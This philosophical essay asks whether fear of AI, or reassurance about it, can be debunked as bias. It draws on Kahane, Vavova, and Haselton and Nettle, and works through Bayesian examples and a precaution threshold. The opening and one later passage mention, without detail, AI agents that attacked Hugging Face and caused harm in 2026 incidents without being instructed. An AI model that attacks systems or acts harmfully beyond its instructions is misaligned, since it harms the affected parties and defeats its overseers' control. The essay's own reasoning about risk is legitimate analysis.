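Many people had decided whether AI was dangerous long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If they decided only because AI seemed like an outsider, their belief looks poorly founded. Philosophers have studied when a belief's cause counts against it, and their conclusions support critics of AI fears less than those critics might expect.

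### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim just because of what led someone to believe it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonizing skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Some have suggested that the disease led to his views on alienation. Even if it did, anyone who wants to refute those views has to find a flaw in his reasons for them.

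Every belief has a cause, and some causes are also good reasons. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of a narrator who believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it.

A belief's cause counts against it when the cause has no connection with the truth. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether AI was dangerous would have no reason to trust the result. Kahane calls such processes "off track". A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because an off-track process explains it. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* describes a hypothetical virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. People who learn that they have the virus can no longer rely on that belief, although sunlight may still be dangerous.

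Showing that an off-track process explains a belief is harder than it looks. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no objection to relativity. The off-track process has to explain the belief so completely that evidence plays no part in the explanation. Suppose a woman starts reading about AI because a film frightened her, and then spends a year studying how developers train models. The film may explain very little of what she now believes.

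A belief's psychological origin counts against it most when the belief rests on intuition alone. The philosopher Boudry discusses the theory that people believe in gods because they are too quick to detect agents. He accepts that this origin would be irrelevant if we had incontrovertible direct evidence of God, but he thinks we don't, so it matters. Beliefs about the dangers of AI fall between these two cases. The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence that AI agents can do harm without being told to, but beliefs about whether AI will cause a catastrophe can still rest largely on intuition.

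### What a worried intuition is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a debunking argument can achieve. Suppose someone who has not yet consulted their intuitions considers 1,000 possible futures equally likely. AI is dangerous in 100 of them, so the person starts with a 10% probability that AI is dangerous.

Now suppose that people intuitively worry about AI 90% of the time when it is dangerous and 60% of the time when it isn't. They will worry in 90 of the 100 dangerous futures and in 540 of the 900 safe ones. A worried person must be in one of these 630 futures, and AI is dangerous in 90 of them, or about 14%, so the intuition is only weak evidence of danger.

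If people would worry 90% of the time whether or not the future is dangerous, they worry in 90 dangerous futures and 810 safe ones, so 10% of the futures in which they worry are dangerous. The intuition then provides no evidence about the danger, and a person who had moved up to 14% because of it should go back to 10%.

The person should not conclude that the probability of AI being dangerous is zero. As Kahane says, a debunking argument can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but not that the claim is false. To go below 10%, the person would need some evidence that AI is safe.

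Going back to 10% also assumes that the intuition hadn't already influenced that number. Someone who chose 10% because robots make them uneasy needs a new starting point, perhaps based on how often earlier technologies caused disasters.

The same reasoning applies to public opinion. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that if evolution explains why we all share an attitude, our agreement is no reason to think it justified. If everyone would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, a poll showing that most Americans are concerned is no better evidence of danger than one person's fear.

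### When bias is only a possibility

Nobody has shown that outgroup suspicion produces the fear of AI, so a worried person can only suspect that it affects them. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) describes a similar situation. You take part in an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards one interpretation of the data, but they won't say which half you were in.

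You should now be less confident that pet therapy works. Replying that it does work, so you must have been in the lucky half, would assume what is in doubt. The experimenter might conceivably have been influenced by hidden cues too, but has no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief in question or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must first prove their own reliability. She agrees with White that it would lead to doubt about almost everything, since people can't check all their beliefs at once without relying on some of them.

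The real evidence of bias is less clear than the experimenters' letter. In the AI example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a person's worry is pure distortion, which would occur 90% of the time whether or not AI is dangerous, and a 50% chance that it is the slightly informative kind. On average across the two cases, the worry would occur 90% of the time if AI is dangerous and 75% of the time if it isn't. Learning that the person is worried would then raise the probability that AI is dangerous from 10% to about 12%.

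The independence rule also applies to debunkers. A critic can't assume that AI is harmless in order to conclude that fear of it is prejudice, and then use that prejudice as evidence that AI is harmless. Hanson's argument comes close to this circularity, because it works only if AIs are no more dangerous than our human descendants.

### Arguments that frightened people find

Many people who worry about AI have arguments as well as intuitions, and debunking an intuition does not weaken a separate argument. Instrumental convergence is one such argument. If an argument this persuasive is three times as likely to be available when the danger is real as when it is not, its availability raises the chance of danger from 10% to 25%, because odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9.

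This holds only if bias didn't help produce the argument. Kahane distinguishes people who form a belief for bad reasons and later find good ones from people whose later reasons are also products of the bias. A frightened person may keep looking until they find an argument that supports their fear, which makes the argument weaker evidence.

Suppose each argument has a 30% chance of looking persuasive if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't, independently of the other arguments. The table shows what a listener should conclude on hearing that someone has found at least one persuasive argument.

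| Arguments tried | Chance that at least one persuades, if AI is dangerous | Same chance, if AI is safe | Chance of danger after hearing of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 14% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 11% |

The listener could learn much more if the person also reported the arguments that failed. We would expect three in ten arguments to succeed if AI were dangerous and one in ten if it were safe. People who write about AI risk, on either side, seldom publish the arguments they tried and gave up on.

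Bias can also make an argument look better than it is. If fear made every argument that something is dangerous seem persuasive, finding one persuasive would not be evidence that it was sound.

But other people can check an argument, which they can't do with a feeling. Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open would still hold if they had been terrified of AI when they proved it. Bias can more easily affect the steps that nobody can prove, such as the judgement that a trained AI would give people's interests too little weight. Someone who would like those steps to be wrong is the best person to check them.

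### Who chooses to work on AI risk

Experts' opinions are also weaker evidence if people become experts because they already hold those opinions. Kahane gives an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Philosophers generally think that Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give its user any experience they liked, refutes the view that only pleasure is good for people. Many undergraduates are not convinced, but few of those undergraduates become philosophers. Philosophers' agreement may therefore partly reflect who stayed in the subject.

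AI experts gave higher estimates of catastrophe than superforecasters. One possible reason, according to an article that Hanson quotes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, is that the experts chose their field because they believed it was important.

This effect can be large. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 computer science students are worried about an AI catastrophe, and half of the worried students go into AI safety but only 1% of the others do. The field gains 50 worried people and 9 unworried ones. About 85% of its new members are worried, compared with 10% of the students, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

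Training may then make people more alike. Vavova discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic ones, such as "it is raining". Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The students may have picked up their views from charismatic teachers. If AI safety researchers learned from the same few people, their agreement might have a similar cause.

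Copying can also spread mistakes without a charismatic teacher. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports a mathematical model and an experiment in which people who learned by watching others' choices sometimes all settled on the wrong one. This happened only when nothing else, such as one mistake being worse than the other, favoured either choice.

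None of this shows that AI safety researchers are wrong. Some students may have become worried because they read good evidence, in which case the field attracts the better informed. People who don't expect a catastrophe are probably also more willing to take jobs building powerful AI, so those engineers may be too relaxed for the same kind of reason. Nobody seems to have asked students how likely they think a catastrophe is before they choose a career and again five years later, which would show how much of the difference was there at the start.

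Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI organisations, thinks incentives explain some of the alarm. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he says warnings of extinction attract attention and investors, and that big AI companies have used them to push for rules that burden their competitors. He has also seen people give a mild warning, enjoy the praise, and become more alarmist. He thinks some then feel they have to stay consistent with what they said before.

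These incentives would exist even if AI were harmless, so they could distort reasoning about it. But Ng offers personal observations and doesn't say how common the pattern is. He also admits that people's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance ultimately matter most. Incentives can also favour reassurance, since a company that sells AI has good commercial reasons to tell customers the technology is safe.

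Accusations of bias can easily end a discussion. Ballantyne (2015) describes how people discount the opinions of opponents they think are biased, so the disagreement shakes their confidence less. For example, the philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political views despite Robert Nozick's disagreement, partly because he thought Nozick was biased. Such discounting is reasonable when there is independent evidence of bias, but if both sides in the AI debate do it on suspicion alone, neither can learn from the other.

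### The same test for reassurance

A person can also feel reassured about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is safe. Suppose people feel reassured 80% of the time if AI is safe and 40% of the time if it is dangerous. Someone who initially puts the chance of danger at 10% should then lower it to about 5% on feeling reassured. If they learn that people would feel reassured 80% of the time either way, this debunks their reassurance, and they should raise their estimate back to 10%.

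Friendly conversation may falsely reassure people, since it made the students in Istanbul trust robots more without teaching them what robots are like. Experience with ordinary software may do the same. Someone who has used spreadsheets for thirty years may expect any program to be a controllable tool, as some experts in Field's survey expected of AI. These are plausible guesses, but there seems to be no study of whether friendly conversation or software experience makes people underestimate the danger.

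A different mistake is to expect other minds or processes to choose the solutions we would choose. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008) takes its main example from biology. Some biologists once expected animals to limit their own breeding for the good of the group when food was short. When the biologist Michael Wade tested this by repeatedly selecting insect populations with few adults, the adults evolved to eat the young, especially female young, rather than to breed less. The biologists hadn't thought of this way of keeping numbers down because they would never have considered it themselves.

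In the version of the essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky defines optimism as ranking the possibilities by your own preferences, and says that the example is partly about AI. Someone who asks an AI to reduce hospital waiting times might picture it scheduling more surgeons, when it could also turn patients away. A commenter thought Yudkowsky was too optimistic about humans, who have often responded to shortages by enslaving their neighbours. This supports the general point, since it suggests that people can misjudge even their own species in this way. But a language model, unlike natural selection, has learned from human writing, so the insect example may exaggerate how far an AI's solutions would differ from ours.

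There is better evidence that people overestimate their own control. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, review research on such "positive illusions" and suggest that they were useful because people who think they can succeed will try. This overconfidence works well as long as failure does little harm, but people who overestimate their control over a powerful AI might not be able to try again.

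People may also be slow to fear new dangers. Haselton and Nettle report that people need less evidence to learn to fear snakes and spiders than to learn to fear guns, cars or electrical outlets, although the latter are now much more dangerous. A humanoid robot with an angry face might set off an ancient fear of hostile strangers, but a data centre is more like an electrical outlet, so people may be slow to fear it.

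### Snakes, sticks and precaution

Haselton and Nettle use error management theory to explain both fearful and hopeful biases. Suppose an animal sees a long, thin shape in the grass. If it runs from a stick, it wastes a little energy, but if it ignores a snake, it may die. When one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. In one of their examples, there are nine sticks for every snake, and missing a snake is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. The animal should then run even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like the shape it sees.

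Haselton and Nettle think people evolved to be too suspicious of strangers, because missing a hostile one was more dangerous than imagining one. They expect less suspicion within groups, where wrongly suspecting someone could start a damaging quarrel. They cite experiments in which darkness strengthened people's stereotypes of other ethnic groups as violent but had little effect on stereotypes of them as lazy or ignorant. If people class AI as an outgroup, they may therefore be too ready to think it hostile.

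Even with such a bias, their suspicion would still be some evidence of danger, just as a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast still goes off more often when there is a fire. It would be like the worry in the earlier calculation that occurs 90% of the time when there is danger and 60% of the time when there isn't. It is uncertain whether human suspicion works even that well for AI, since our ancestors never encountered it.

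The evidence that these biases affect behavior is also mixed. Efferson and colleagues tried to prime participants to be quicker to detect agents, but detected no effect on their choices. When one mistake had worse consequences than the other, though, participants did change their choices to avoid it.

The difference between beliefs and choices matters for AI. Haselton and Nettle say someone "believes" there is a snake if they behave or reason as if there were one. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that a person can behave that way without any mistaken belief. A hiker can step around a snake-like shape while thinking it is almost certainly a stick.

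Suppose that a missed threat costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and let *p* be the chance that the threat is real. Ignoring it costs 99*p* on average, and taking precautions costs 1 − *p*. Precautions are the better choice when

99*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/100.

If a missed threat is *z* times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when the chance of a threat is above 1/(1 + *z*). For *z* = 99, that threshold is 1%.

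Efferson and colleagues illustrate this with a bet that has a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Anyone who takes the bet will probably lose, but they should take it anyway. Similarly, someone can support precautions against AI while believing that it will probably turn out to be harmless. If a person's worried intuition loses its force and their estimate of the risk goes back from 14% to 10%, they are still far above the 1% threshold.

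The figure of 99 is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the precaution. Testing a model for another month would do fairly little harm if the model were safe, but a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could do a great deal if AI would have been safe, for example by delaying medical treatments. If missing the threat were only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 20%, and a 10% chance of danger would not justify the ban. The calculation also assumes that the precaution works.

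High stakes lower the probability at which it makes sense to act, but they don't make the danger more probable. Someone who forgets this can count the stakes twice. Suppose the evidence supports only a 0.5% chance of danger, below the 1% threshold for acting, but fear of extinction leads a person to estimate 2%. They will take an unjustified precaution. If the evidence supports 2% but a charming chatbot lowers their estimate to 0.5%, they will do nothing and risk a mistake 99 times as bad as a needless precaution.
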